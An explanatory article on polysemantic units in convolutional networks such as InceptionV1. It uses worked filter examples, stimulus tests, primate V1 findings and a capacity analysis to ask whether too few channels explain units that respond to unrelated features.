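# Polysemantic neurons in narrow convolutional layers: does a shortage of channels explain them?

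## Channels, features and units with more than one meaning

A convolutional neural network is a computer model, used mostly for images, that learns many small pattern detectors from example pictures. Some detectors respond to one easily described thing, such as curves that bend a certain way or the heads of dogs. Others respond to things with no obvious connection, such as a colour and a line orientation. Researchers call these polysemantic neurons, after the linguists' term for a word with several meanings. The usual explanation is that a layer has too few detectors for all the things worth detecting in images, so several of those things share a detector. That may well be right for some layers, but other mechanisms would produce the same kind of detector, and a picture of what a detector responds to is often not enough to tell which mechanism produced it.

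### What a filter computes

A colour image is three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. A convolutional filter is a small block of weights, say three pixels wide, three high and three deep, with one slice of depth for each colour. The network lays the block over a patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the number beneath it, adds up the products and adds a constant, the bias. Then it shifts the block along and does the same again with the same weights, until it has covered the whole image. The output of filter $k$ at position $(x, y)$ is

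$$z_k(x,y) = b_k + \sum_{c}\sum_{i,j} w_k(i,j,c)\; a_c(x+i,\,y+j)$$

where $a_c$ is the input grid number $c$, $w_k$ holds the weights and $b_k$ is the bias.

Suppose the filter's weights are +1 down the left column, 0 down the middle and −1 down the right, the same for all three colours, and its bias is zero. This filter measures vertical edges. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, the output is 0 on an evenly lit patch because the two sides cancel. The output is 9 (three rows times three colours) when the left column is white and the right column is black, and −9 when they are swapped.

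A rectified linear unit, or ReLU, then replaces the sum $z$ with $\max(0, z)$, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The −9 becomes 0, so the filter now responds only to vertical edges with the light side on the left. Activity at a given spot excites the detector if the weight there is positive and inhibits it if the weight is negative.

A channel is the grid of outputs that one filter produces across all positions. A layer has many filters, so it produces many channels, which the next layer takes as input just as the first layer takes red, green and blue. Each filter in the next layer has one slice of weights per input channel. This lets later layers detect complicated things by combining channels. For example, a filter can put positive weights on a fur channel and an eye channel.

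Strictly, a neuron is one of these output numbers, from one filter at one position. *Feature Visualization*, a 2017 article on making images that strongly activate chosen parts of a network, writes layer[x, y, z] for a neuron and layer[:, :, z] for a whole channel. But every position in a channel uses the same weights, so a channel of 28 by 28 positions amounts to 784 copies of one detector, and it makes sense to count them once. In papers on image networks, "neuron 55" nearly always means channel 55. "Unit" is a less confusing word for a channel treated as one detector.

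### InceptionV1 and its bottlenecks

Most case studies of polysemantic units come from one network, which the interpretability literature calls InceptionV1. *Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) introduced it as GoogLeNet. The network scores a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels against the 1,000 categories of the ImageNet competition, many of them dog breeds. It is small and old by current standards, has 22 layers with weights, and applies a ReLU after every convolution.

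Szegedy and colleagues use "width" for the number of units at each level of a network, which in a convolutional layer is the number of channels. If two consecutive convolutional layers both get twice as many filters, the computation in the second roughly quadruples, because it has twice as many filters and each one takes twice as many channels as input.

They reduced this with the Inception module. The network has nine of these in a row, labelled 3a to 5b. (Researchers write "mixed4e" for module 4e, and so on.) Each module runs filters of several sizes side by side and stacks the resulting channels. Module 3a receives 192 channels. One branch applies 64 filters of size 1×1, which take weighted sums of the channels at a single position. Another reduces the 192 channels to 96 with 1×1 filters, then applies 128 filters of size 3×3. A third reduces the 192 to 16, then applies 32 filters of size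 5×5. A pooling branch, which keeps the largest value in each neighbourhood, adds 32 more channels. The module outputs 256 channels, or about 200,000 numbers per image, which researchers count as 256 units.

That reduction from 192 channels to 16 is a bottleneck, a layer that passes information from many channels through fewer. Going straight from 192 channels to 32 with 5×5 filters would take 153,600 weights, while going through 16 channels first takes 15,872. Later modules reduce the channels by a larger factor, and in module 5a the corresponding branch goes from 832 channels to 32. Szegedy and colleagues wrote that compressed information is "harder to model", and they wanted to compress only where the computation would otherwise grow too much.

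Sixteen channels is few next to 192, but it is a shortage only if the branch needs to carry more than sixteen features, and Szegedy and colleagues chose the widths with a computing budget in mind, not a count of features. The units that people usually study are the outputs of a branch, not the channels inside its bottleneck. In *Zoom In*, the essay that made InceptionV1 the standard example, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) multiply the weights on either side of the bottleneck together and treat the product as one set of connections, though they note that this skips a ReLU. A polysemantic unit in the published catalogues may therefore sit just after a narrow layer without being part of it.

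### Features, and units that have several

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents and uses, such as redness or a vertical edge. Definitions differ a good deal, but they roughly agree on this. Olah and colleagues count any single number computed from the input as a feature, and call it meaningful if it genuinely responds to something one can put into words. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety A Review*, define features as the pieces that cannot be broken down into simpler independent factors, whether or not humans have a name for them. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, add the causal condition that changing the activity that carries a feature must change the model's behavior in the matching way.

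A monosemantic unit, which Olah and colleagues call "pure", responds to one feature. A polysemantic unit responds to two or more unrelated features, any one of which is enough to activate it. Barez and colleagues apply their causal condition here too, so a unit that is strongly active for both red and vertical edges would not count as polysemantic unless intervening on it also affected how the model handles both. Most of the well-known examples were first identified by people looking at pictures rather than by a test that strict.

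The word "unrelated" makes the definition awkward to apply. A unit that responds to a vertical edge whichever side is light has two triggers, but it wouldn't be called polysemantic, since both are vertical edges. Olah and colleagues describe a more complex case, a unit that responds to dog heads facing either left or right, which the network detects along two separate pathways and then merges. Any unit with several triggers is called "multifaceted", a term that *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) traces to 2016 work by Nguyen and colleagues. Polysemantic units are multifaceted units whose triggers have nothing in common.

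A judgment that a unit responds to unrelated things is always provisional, because the observer may lack the concept that connects them. In the discussion under *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one reader imagines somebody studying a gauge that goes up both when a system gets warmer and when two separate gases mix. The observer concludes that the gauge is polysemantic, but it measures entropy, a concept the observer doesn't have.

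### Either, both, or something in common

Researchers usually start studying a unit by listing its top images, the photographs from a large collection that activate it most. A list full of red doors, red posts and white window frames could come from at least three quite different units.

An either-or unit responds to red and also responds to vertical edges. Either one is enough. This is the polysemantic case.

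A jointly selective unit responds only to a combination of properties. A unit selective for red vertical edges, for example, does not respond to a red wall or a grey door frame. It detects one feature, even though describing that feature takes three words.

A shared-property unit responds to something that red objects and vertical edges both tend to have. For example, if the edge filter described earlier lost its weights on green and blue, it would measure only how far the red value falls from left to right. It would respond to the right-hand side of a red post against a dark background, and equally to an edge between light grey and black, because light grey contains plenty of red light. Its top images would show red things and vertical edges, even though it detects only one simple quantity.

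Photographs are a poor way to separate the three, since a red door offers red, vertical edges and red vertical edges all at once. An either-or unit that adds up its evidence may even respond most to images that contain both, and then its list looks like the list of a jointly selective unit. Simple artificial images do better:

| Test image | Either-or unit | Jointly selective unit | Shared-property unit |
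|---|---|---|---|
| Plain red, no edges | responds | silent | silent |
| Vertical edge, light grey to black | responds | silent | responds |
| Vertical edge, red to black | responds | responds | responds |
| Vertical edge, green to black | responds | silent | silent |

The plain red field is the most informative stimulus here because only the either-or unit responds to it. Tests for higher-level units are harder to design because the experimenter must first guess the shared property. The LessWrong explainer *what are polysemantic neurons* gives the example of a unit that responds to cats and cars, which might be a sleekness detector. If so, it should also respond to snakes and ferrets. A negative result would rule out sleekness, but not a shared property that nobody has thought of.

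Automated judging of top images has the same problem. *DUNE* (2026), which is about disentangling polysemantic units, uses three vision-language models to compare units by the nine images that activate them most strongly. The models' instructions define a unit as coherent if most of its images share a nameable attribute, such as an object category, colour, texture or shape. That rule is sensible for its purpose, but a jointly selective unit would pass it, and so would an either-or unit whose top nine happened to be seven red images and two images of edges.

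It is also unclear how much a tidy list of top examples proves. Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021), cited in the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), found coherent patterns among the top examples for random directions (arbitrary weighted mixtures of units) about as often as for trained units. *Feature Visualization* reports that random directions in InceptionV1 also often seem interpretable, but less often than single units do.

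The related neuroscience term "mixed selectivity" causes some confusion. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* treats it as the neuroscientists' name for polysemanticity. Shi and colleagues distinguish the two, using mixed selectivity for responses to combinations of task variables, which is closer to the jointly selective unit. The distinction seems worth keeping, because a unit that responds only to red and a vertical edge together is not evidence that the layer had too few channels.

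### Why the cause matters

Polysemantic units make it harder to work out what a network does from its weights. Olah and colleagues point out that if a unit with five meanings connects to another unit with five meanings, that one weight stands for 25 possible connections, which nobody can consider one at a time. The remedy depends on the cause of the mixing. If the cause is a shortage of channels, widening the layer should fix it, and the only drawback is the extra computation. Otherwise, widening may do nothing, and the result could be a bigger network that takes four times the computation and is just as hard to read.

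The main candidates are these:

- The layer has fewer channels than features to carry, so by the pigeonhole principle, which *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) invokes for exactly this purpose, the features cannot all have a unit to themselves.
- The network gives its features overlapping directions across many units, an arrangement known as superposition, and this costs little when the features rarely occur together, so the amount of mixing depends on rarity as well as on width.
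- The features are perfectly separate but lie along directions that cut across the units, much as a map stays accurate when someone turns it so that north no longer points up.
- Noise during training, for instance from switching units off at random, favours spreading each feature over several units as insurance.
- Chance puts two features on the same unit at the random start of training and training then strengthens the overlap, which Lecomte and colleagues (2024), in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, show can happen even with ample units.
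- The unit was never polysemantic, and people mistook a combination or a shared property for two unrelated features.

Much of the literature does not distinguish between the first two. *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws* (2026), for example, summarises the superposition hypothesis as the claim that polysemanticity arises from limited width, in a sentence that does not mention rarity. Barez and colleagues point out that observing polysemantic neurons does not show that superposition causes them. Several of these mechanisms could operate in the same layer at once, and according to Shi and colleagues, nobody has yet measured how much each contributes in a trained model.

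## How one filter can respond to both a colour and a line orientation

A convolutional filter only multiplies and adds, so adding the weights that detect one thing to the weights that detect another, unrelated thing makes a filter that responds to both. Doing this by hand for a colour and an edge shows exactly how a polysemantic unit works, and how small a change would make it jointly selective.

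### Adding the weights

Take two filters that each cover a 3×3 patch in red, green and blue. The edge filter has weights of −0.5 in the left column, 0 in the middle and +0.5 on the right, the same for all three colours, so it responds when the right-hand side is lighter. The colour filter has the same weights at all nine pixels, +0.5 for red and −0.25 each for green and blue. It measures how much redder than grey the patch is. The sum of the two looks like this:

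| Weights for | Left column | Middle column | Right column |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Green | −0.75 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| Blue | −0.75 | −0.25 | 0.25 |

The filter outputs 4.5 for a plain red patch, where red is 1 everywhere and green and blue are 0. The edge weights cancel, because every row contributes −0.5 + 0 + 0.5, and the colour weights contribute 9 × 0.5.

A grey vertical edge, with brightness 0, 0.5 and 1 across the three columns, also produces an output of 4.5. The edge weights contribute 0.5 for each of the three rows in each of the three colours, which adds up to 4.5. The colour weights contribute nothing, because a grey pixel has equal amounts of the three colours and 0.5 − 0.25 − 0.25 = 0.

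Each half of the filter responds only to its own stimulus, but the whole filter outputs 4.5 for both, so nobody can tell a red wall from a grey door frame by the output alone.

Another, less obvious problem is that the two halves of the sum can cancel. For a vertical edge from black to cyan (green plus blue), the edge weights contribute 3. But cyan is the opposite of red, so the colour weights contribute −2.25 and the output is only 0.75.

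### Multiplying them instead

The same ingredients can also make a jointly selective filter. Instead of adding the column weight and the colour weight at each pixel, multiply them. (Then multiply everything by four, to get round numbers.) The red weights come out as −1, 0, +1 across the columns, and the green and blue weights as +0.5, 0, −0.5. This filter prefers red on the right and cyan on the left. Here is how the two compare, where each edge has a middle column halfway between its two sides:

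| Patch | Added weights | Multiplied weights |
|---|---|---|
| Plain red | 4.5 | 0 |
| Grey edge, dark to light | 4.5 | 0 |
| Edge, black to red | 3.75 | 3 |
| Edge, black to cyan | 0.75 | −3 |
| Edge, cyan to red | −1.5 | 6 |
| Two red columns, then a white one | 6 | −3 |

The multiplied filter outputs zero for plain red and for a grey edge, even without a threshold. It detects one feature, a vertical boundary with red on the right.

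The last row of the table shows how misleading a filter's top images can be. An output of 6 is the highest the added filter can produce for any patch, so its top images would mostly show red things with something white to their right. Plain red patches and grey edges would appear further down the list, at three quarters of the maximum output.

### What the threshold does

Most units sit above the first layer and receive channels that already detect something. Suppose one channel, $r$, measures redness and another, $v$, measures vertical edges, and both run from 0 (absent) to 1 (clearly present). A 1×1 filter in the next layer gives each a weight of 1 and has a bias of $-b$, so after the ReLU its output is

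$$u = \max(0,\; r + v - b)$$

| At this position | $r + v$ | Output with $b = 0.5$ | Output with $b = 1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Red only | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Vertical edge only | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Both | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

A unit with $b = 0.5$ responds to either feature, while a unit with the same weights and $b = 1.5$ responds only when both are present. Anyone who traced the connections and ignored the bias would describe both units the same way and be wrong about one of them.

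The first-layer filter works the same way. If the added filter has a bias of −5, plain red and grey edges both come to −0.5, which the ReLU turns into 0, while the red-and-white patch still gives 1.

Whether a unit is either-or or jointly selective also depends on how strong its inputs are. A ReLU has no upper limit, so in a real network $r$ might well reach 2 for a very saturated red. The jointly selective unit ($b = 1.5$) would then respond to red alone and look either-or. The either-or unit ($b = 0.5$) looks jointly selective if the experimenter uses only faint stimuli, because a faint red (0.3) and a faint edge (0.3) activate it together but not separately. A fair test has to use input strengths that ordinary photographs produce.

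### How a later layer can separate the two

An output of 4.5 from the added filter is ambiguous, but the next layer also receives many other numbers. There are at least three ways for that layer to distinguish the inputs that could have produced the 4.5.

The simplest way to separate the two features is to use a second channel that carries one of them alone. Suppose the layer above receives both the polysemantic either-or unit $u$, with $b = 0.5$, and the redness channel $r$. A filter in that layer can then detect edges by computing $u - 0.5r$, which is 0 for red alone, 0.5 for an edge alone and 1 for both.

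The next layer can also separate the two features when the other channel is mixed. For example, the first layer could have another filter whose weights are the edge weights minus the colour weights. After the ReLU, plain red gives 4.5 in the first channel and 0 in the second, a grey edge gives 4.5 in both, and plain cyan gives 0 in the first and 4.5 in the second. A next-layer unit that adds the two channels and subtracts 4.5 responds only to the grey edge, and one that subtracts the second channel from the first responds only to the red. The two first-layer channels carry two features, so there is no shortage of channels, yet both would look polysemantic.

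The remaining way to tell the colour from the line is specific to convolutional networks, because each channel is a grid of outputs. In the middle of a red wall, the added filter gives 4.5 at every position. At a grey edge, it gives 4.5 in one column of positions, 2.25 in the columns on either side, and 0 beyond that. A next-layer filter with weights −1, 2 and −1 across three neighbouring positions therefore gets 0 from the wall and 4.5 from the edge, using only the one ambiguous channel. Many discussions of polysemantic units leave this out and treat a channel as a single number per image.

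The information is lost only if the network discards the spatial pattern and has no other channel with a different mix of the two features. Suppose it keeps just the largest value in the grid. A picture filled by a red wall and a picture of a grey edge then both produce 4.5, and later processing cannot distinguish them.

### Colours and edges in InceptionV1's early layers

This shows only that such units are possible. In trained networks, most first-layer filters are of two simple types. Gabor filters detect a small patch of stripes at one angle, and colour-contrast detectors respond where two colours meet, usually near-opposites such as blue and yellow. Dynamically Typed's *Distill*, a newsletter item about a 2020 survey of InceptionV1's first five layers by Chris Olah and collaborators, reports that 85% of the first layer's filters, about 54 of 64, belong to these two types.

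A Gabor filter that is insensitive to colour is an edge or stripe detector. A colour-contrast detector is more or less the multiplied filter from the table above, since it responds to a boundary between two colours. So joint selectivity seems to be the most common way for a first-layer filter to combine colour with orientation. InceptionV1's first-layer filters are untidier than those of most networks, perhaps because its training predates techniques that help the learning signal reach the early layers. An untidy Gabor filter with some leftover colour preference would behave a little like the added filter. Some of the remaining 15% of filters, which are in neither family, may strongly resemble the added filter, but being in neither family does not show that they do.

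The second layer contains either-or units, such as the "complex Gabor" unit. It receives positive weights from several Gabor filters at similar angles, including pairs that detect the same edge with the light and dark sides swapped. Any one of these inputs is enough to activate it, as in the unit with $b = 0.5$, but here they all detect versions of one feature.

In the third layer, about a quarter of the units are line detectors, and others detect colour contrast, textures and tiny curves. The fourth layer has units that detect the absence of colour through negative weights from nearly every colour channel. The fifth layer (module 3b) has boundary detectors, which combine several signs that one object ends and another begins, such as a change of colour or a change from fine texture to coarse. They largely ignore the direction of the change. Because such a unit responds to both colour changes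 and texture changes, it may well look polysemantic to somebody who hasn't thought of "boundary". Module 3b also contains curve detectors that respond to curves at their preferred orientation whatever the colour, and many units that respond to so many things that nobody has found a description for them.

The survey's families are useful, but people assigned units to them by inspecting pictures, example photographs and weights, and spent only a few minutes on some of the 1,056 units. The families are also named for what their units mainly detect, so a unit filed under lines could have a colour preference that nobody measured.

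### Measuring both in the same unit

To tell whether a filter responds to both colour and line orientation, researchers have to measure its response to each separately. Most studies of colour in these networks measure only the response to colour.

In *Understanding Trained CNNs by Indexing Neuron Selectivity*, Rafegas, Vanrell and colleagues (2017) studied VGG-M, a network trained on ImageNet with five convolutional layers of 96 to 512 units. For each unit, they averaged up to 100 of the image patches that activated it most, giving more weight to stronger responses. Their colour selectivity index measures how far the colours in that average spread from the line between black and white. By this index, 40% of units in the first layer are colour selective, compared with 30% in the second and about 20% in the deeper layers. When they gave the network grey versions of the photographs, its error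 rate rose from 27.5% to 51.1%.

But the index doesn't distinguish a unit that responds to either a colour or an orientation from one that requires both. The top patches of the added filter would be reddish and contain edges, as would those of a real detector of red edges. A unit that responded equally to red and cyan would wrongly score as indifferent to colour, because its patches would average out to grey.

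In a companion paper, *Color Representation in CNNs*, Rafegas and Vanrell (2017) used synthetic versions of images as well as photographs. They described "strong color-shape entanglement" in deeper layers, where units represent coloured object parts, or an object against its surroundings. That sounds like joint selectivity. They later found that individual colour-selective units in the first and last convolutional layers were also sensitive to orientation. But jointly selective units and units that respond to colour and orientation separately would both vary their response with colour and angle, so an experiment needs to include plain colour and grey edges to distinguish them.

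The closest thing to the right experiment comes from Harris, Mihai and Hare (2020), in *How Convolutional Neural Network Architecture Biases Learned Opponency and Colour Tuning*. They trained small networks to sort the CIFAR-10 photographs into ten categories, then showed every unit two sets of artificial images. One set consisted of grey striped patterns (gratings) at many angles, stripe widths and positions. The other consisted of plain colours from all round the hue circle. They compared each response with the unit's output for a black image. If some gratings push the output above that baseline and others push it below, the unit is "spatially opponent", and if plain colours do the same it is "hue opponent". Most of the hue-opponent units turned out to be spatially opponent as well. (They also varied the width of one early layer, which bears on the width experiments further on.)

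These units respond both to plain colour without edges and to stripes without colour, as the added filter does. Before its ReLU, that filter gives +4.5 for red, −4.5 for cyan, and positive or negative values for a grating depending on where the stripes fall. The multiplied filter would give zero for every plain colour and every grey grating, so the procedure would classify it as unresponsive to both colour and orientation. Harris and colleagues found that only a small fraction of units were unaffected by any grating. This suggests that units responding only to colour and orientation together are rare in their networks, and that some degree of response to either one alone is common.

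However, "some degree" may be very little. They reasonably set no minimum response size, because each unit has its own scale. An ordinary edge detector would count as opponent to both if its red weights added up to slightly more than zero and its blue weights to slightly less. Probably many of the units they counted are edge detectors with a faint colour bias, or colour detectors with a faint orientation bias, and few are as evenly balanced as the worked example.

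In a network whose second layer had just four units, three were opponent to both the plain colours and the gratings. The fourth responded most to blue among the plain colours, and it also responded to every grating, most strongly to stripes within a 45-degree range of angles. A grey stripe contains blue light, so a plain detector of blue light would respond to both, leaving only the mild preference for certain angles to explain.

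Taylor and Xu (2021), in *Joint representation of color and form in convolutional neural networks*, studied whole layers rather than single units. They showed five trained networks, including GoogLeNet (InceptionV1), 50 objects in 12 colours each. For each object, they measured how similar the patterns of activity across a layer were for different colours. If the layer handles colour independently of shape, these similarities should be the same for a top hat as for a necklace. In the first layer they nearly were, with correlations between objects above 0.98 in all five networks. The correlations fell in later layers, both for the objects and for plain coloured bars at different angles. They fell much less in networks with random weights, so most of the effect comes from training.

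Taylor and Xu explain that this can be consistent with the finding of first-layer units that are sensitive to both colour and angle. If every unit for vertical red-green edges has a counterpart for vertical blue-yellow ones, then each unit is mixed, but the layer as a whole treats the colours alike at every angle. The worked filters also show that units that simply add a colour signal to an edge signal count as independent on this measure, because the colour changes the output by the same amount whatever the edge. The measure picks up interactions, in which the effect of a colour depends on the shape. Thresholds and multiplied weights produce these interactions. The fall in later layers is therefore evidence that joint coding grows with depth, not that units respond to two unrelated things.

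### The same mixture in visual cortex

Neuroscientists have faced the same question about the primary visual cortex, or V1, the first area of the cortex to process input from the eyes. In *Color and orientation are jointly coded and spatially organized*, Garg, Li and colleagues (2019) found that many neurons in macaque V1 handle both colour and form, although the standard view had long been that separate neurons do so. They recorded from large numbers of cells at once using a protein that glows when a neuron is active. They surveyed over 4,000 neurons, according to Science News' *Vision cells can pull double duty in the brain*. The animals saw roughly 500 combinations of colour and pattern, including coloured gratings with no variation in brightness and grey gratings.

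*Representation and Spatial Organization of Color and Orientation*, a UC San Diego doctoral thesis on the same kind of recordings, reports that 46.4% of neurons in V1's upper layers preferred coloured gratings to grey ones, and 19.1% responded more than twice as strongly to the coloured ones. The 19.1% is made up of 11.6% that were also strongly selective for orientation and 7.5% that were not.

The 11.6% seem selective for both colour and orientation. They respond less than half as strongly to a grey grating as to a coloured one, and they also respond weakly to a coloured grating at the wrong angle. Gratings don't test the response to a plain red field, but other recordings provide some evidence about it. De and Horwitz (2018), in *Spatiochromatic integration by double opponent neurons in macaque V1*, studied "double-opponent" neurons, which have opposite colour preferences in different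 parts of the area of the visual field they respond to. These neurons respond most to colour boundaries and only weakly to uniform colour. Many of them do little more than take a weighted sum of their inputs, so the multiplied filter is a reasonable approximation of such a neuron.

The locations of the cells also provide evidence. Chatterjee, Ohki and Reid (2021), in *Chromatic micromaps in primary visual cortex*, found that neurons that respond to uniform colour form clusters, which coincide with the small patches of V1 known as blobs. According to the thesis, neurons that strongly prefer colour lie close to the blobs if they have little orientation preference and far from them if they are selective for orientation. So plain red and red edges appear to activate largely different neurons, which we wouldn't expect if V1 were full of cells like the added filter.

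Many neurons in V1 respond to both coloured and grey patterns. *The physiology and psychophysics of the color-form relationship*, a review, describes "color-luminance" cells that respond almost equally to the two and are equally selective for orientation with either. The patterns that trigger these cells share a property, a boundary at a certain angle, which either colour or brightness can mark. In this respect, the cells resemble InceptionV1's boundary detectors.

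In the Salk Institute's *Deciphering how the brain encodes color and shape* (2019), Peichao Li, one of the researchers, presents joint coding as an efficient way for the brain to encode what it sees, and nobody in this literature treats it as a fault. It does require more neurons. Separate detectors for 12 colours and 12 angles come to 24, while a detector for every pair takes 144. But joint coding preserves which colour belongs to which edge. If a red vertical bar and a green horizontal bar fall within the same small region, the separate detectors for red, green, vertical and horizontal are all active, as they would be for a green vertical bar and a red horizontal one. Detectors for pairs respond differently to the two scenes. Either-or units can't distinguish them, because one unit for "red or vertical" and another for "green or horizontal" would both be active in both scenes.

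## The argument that too few channels force units to be reused

Suppose training rewards a network for carrying 20 features through a layer with 16 channels. The network must then either leave some features out or put more than one feature on the same channel.

A layer that carries more features than it has channels must use at least one channel for more than one feature. A layer carries a feature only if the feature changes the output of at least one channel. If we pick one such channel for each feature, then with 20 features and 16 channels, at least two features must share a channel. This holds even if every feature is spread over many channels.

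A layer with too few channels can leave some features out, an option people tend to forget. *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws*, for example, describes limited width as forcing features into directions that overlap. But a layer with 16 channels and 20 useful features could give each of the 16 most useful its own channel and drop the other four. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small models to compress a list of features into fewer numbers and then rebuild the list. Models without an activation function kept only the most important features, one for each number, because sharing never helps such a linear model. When Elhage and colleagues added a ReLU to the output, the models began to share, provided that the features were rare enough.

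The count also doesn't imply that the features on a shared channel are unrelated. A layer short of channels could merge near neighbours, such as vertical edges and edges five degrees off vertical. The resulting unit would accept a slightly wider range of angles, and anybody looking at it would call it an edge detector. In that case a shortage produces coarse units, not polysemantic ones. To get red and vertical edges onto one unit, the argument needs a further premise about which features are cheapest to combine. (The usual candidate is features that seldom occur together, which the superposition account develops.)

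The argument also assumes that the features outnumber the channels. Nobody has counted the features in a real layer, and the count would depend on how finely one divides them and on whether every pairing of a colour with an angle is a separate feature. The task doesn't determine the number either. The last module of InceptionV1 outputs 1,024 channels, so each of the 1,000 categories could have its own channel. In principle, ten yes-or-no features could label all 1,000, since $2^{10}$ is 1,024, though the network surely uses far more than ten. But some features are more useful than others, and there are probably always more features that would lower the error by some tiny amount than there are channels in any layer. If so, the premise is true but weak, and the interesting question is how a layer divides its channels among features of very unequal value.

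### Measuring a feature's share

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, treat the layer as a budget. Feature $i$ has a direction $W_i$, a list of $m$ numbers that specifies how much the feature adds to each of the $m$ channels. The capacity of the feature is

$$C_i = \frac{(W_i \cdot W_i)^2}{(W_i \cdot W_1)^2 + (W_i \cdot W_2)^2 + \dots + (W_i \cdot W_n)^2}$$

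The dot product $W_i \cdot W_j$ multiplies two directions channel by channel and adds up the results. It is zero when the directions are at right angles, so neither feature interferes with reading the other. The denominator sums over all $n$ features, including $i$ itself, so $C_i$ is 1 if no other feature overlaps with feature $i$ and falls towards 0 as the overlaps grow. A feature that the layer ignores has a direction of all zeros, and Scherlis and colleagues set its capacity to 0.

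Suppose the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and we estimate feature $i$ by taking the dot product of the layer's activity with $W_i$. The capacity $C_i$ is then the squared correlation between the estimate and the feature's true value. A capacity of 0.5 means that half the variance in the estimate comes from the feature and half from interference.

The capacities in a layer add up to at most $m$, the number of channels. Each feature has a list of dot products with all $n$ features, including itself. If we scale each list to length 1, $C_i$ is the square of the $i$-th entry in the $i$-th list. Because the layer has only $m$ channels, all the lists lie in a subspace with at most $m$ dimensions. If we project the unit vector along each of the $n$ coordinate axes onto this subspace, the squared lengths of the projections add up to the subspace's dimension, which is at most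 $m$. For any list of length 1 in the subspace, the square of the $i$-th entry is at most the squared length of the $i$-th projection. The same bound therefore holds for $C_i$, so the capacities add up to at most $m$.

A layer can also use less capacity than it has. Two features in two channels with directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) have a capacity of about 0.74 each, for a total of 1.47 out of a possible 2, although two channels are enough to represent both features fully.

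Features can have full capacity even when the channels are mixed, though. For example, the directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6) are at right angles, so both features have a capacity of 1, yet each feature affects both channels. Scherlis and colleagues mention this case and set it aside. A fractional capacity does guarantee that at least one channel carries more than one feature. Shi and colleagues add that capacity describes only the geometry, and does not establish that later layers can recover the feature or that they use it.

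### Two features on one channel

In the simplest case of sharing, a single channel carries redness $r$ with a weight of +1 and vertical edges $v$ with a weight of −1. The dot product of red with itself is 1, and with the edge it is −1, so the capacity of red is 1 / (1 + 1), or 1/2. The capacity of the edge is also 1/2, so together they use all of the channel's capacity.

The channel holds $r - v$. A later layer can read red as $\max(0, r - v)$ and the edge as $\max(0, v - r)$:

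| Present | Channel | Reading for red | Reading for edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Red only | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Edge only | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The readings are wrong only when both features are present, because the two cancel. Shi and colleagues calculate that if each feature is present with probability $p$, independently of the other, the average squared error is $2p^2$, since both readings are wrong when the features coincide. If red instead gets the whole channel and the edge is always treated as absent, the average squared error is $p$. When each feature is present 5% of the time, the error is 0.005 if they share the channel and 0.05 if the edge is dropped.

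By this comparison, sharing is better whenever $p$ is below 1/2. Shi and colleagues point out, however, that "always absent" isn't the best guess about a dropped feature. Guessing its average value reduces the error to $p(1-p)$, and the sharing scheme in the table is then better only when $p$ is below 1/3. In both cases, the better choice depends on $p$ even though the numbers of features and channels stay the same.

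This textbook case is a poor model of the well-known polysemantic units. InceptionV1's ReLU would turn the −1 into 0 and erase the edge. A bias of 1 would prevent that. The channel would then hold 2 for red alone, 0 for an edge alone and 1 otherwise, and the next layer could still recover both features. But the unit's top images would all be red, and it wouldn't count as polysemantic, because an edge alone sets it to 0 instead of activating it.

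A unit that responds to either feature needs positive weights for both. Each feature's capacity is still 1/2, because the formula squares the dot products and so ignores their sign, but the features are harder for a later layer to tell apart. If the weights are +1 and −1, the later layer can distinguish the features from this one channel unless both are present, whereas if both weights are +1, it needs other channels or the spatial pattern, as with the added filter.

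### Which features get the capacity

Scherlis and colleagues next ask how training should divide the available capacity among features. Moving a small amount of capacity from one feature to another helps if it lowers the error from the second by more than it raises the error from the first. Once no such move helps, every partly represented feature must have the same marginal benefit $\lambda$, the reduction in error per small unit of added capacity.

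For some features, extra capacity would still reduce the error by more than $\lambda$ per unit when they already have a whole dimension. Their capacity stays at 1, the maximum. For others, even the first bit of capacity would reduce the error by less than $\lambda$ per unit, so they get none. The layer therefore ignores some features, partly represents others and gives each of the rest a whole dimension. The derivation assumes only that extra capacity never increases the error and that a set of directions exists for every way of dividing the budget. Scherlis and colleagues prove the second assumption.

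The middle group can be empty. Spreading capacity across features makes sense if each increment a feature receives is worth less than the one before. If each increment is worth more, the best policy is to give one feature all the capacity it needs before starting on the next, so no features share.

To find out when each case applies, Scherlis and colleagues analysed a small model whose hidden units square their inputs. The task is to compute $\sum_i v_i x_i^2$, where $x_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ and $v_i$ is its importance. Each hidden unit takes a weighted sum of the features and squares it, and the network adds up the results. The features are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. Apart from a bias that takes its best value, the average squared error is

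$$(k-1)\sum_i \left(W_i \cdot W_i - v_i\right)^2 + 2\sum_{i \neq j} (W_i \cdot W_j)^2$$

The first part is the penalty for representing features too weakly or not at all. The second is the penalty for interference, in which the network responds to coincidences between features that have nothing to do with the task.

The balance between them depends on $k$, the kurtosis, which here is the average of $x_i^4$. It is high for features that are usually near zero and occasionally large. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3. A feature that is present with probability $p$, and then takes a value drawn uniformly from a range centered on zero, has a kurtosis of $9/(5p)$, which is 36 for a feature present 5% of the time. Rare features therefore have high kurtosis, which makes leaving them out worse relative to interference.

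If the kurtosis is 3 or less, no features share. The $m$ most important ones get a dimension each and the layer ignores the others. Above 3, a feature gets a whole dimension if its importance is at least $\lambda$, and nothing if its importance is at most $2\lambda/(k-1)$. In between, it gets

$$C_i = \frac{(k-1)\,v_i/\lambda - 2}{k-3}$$

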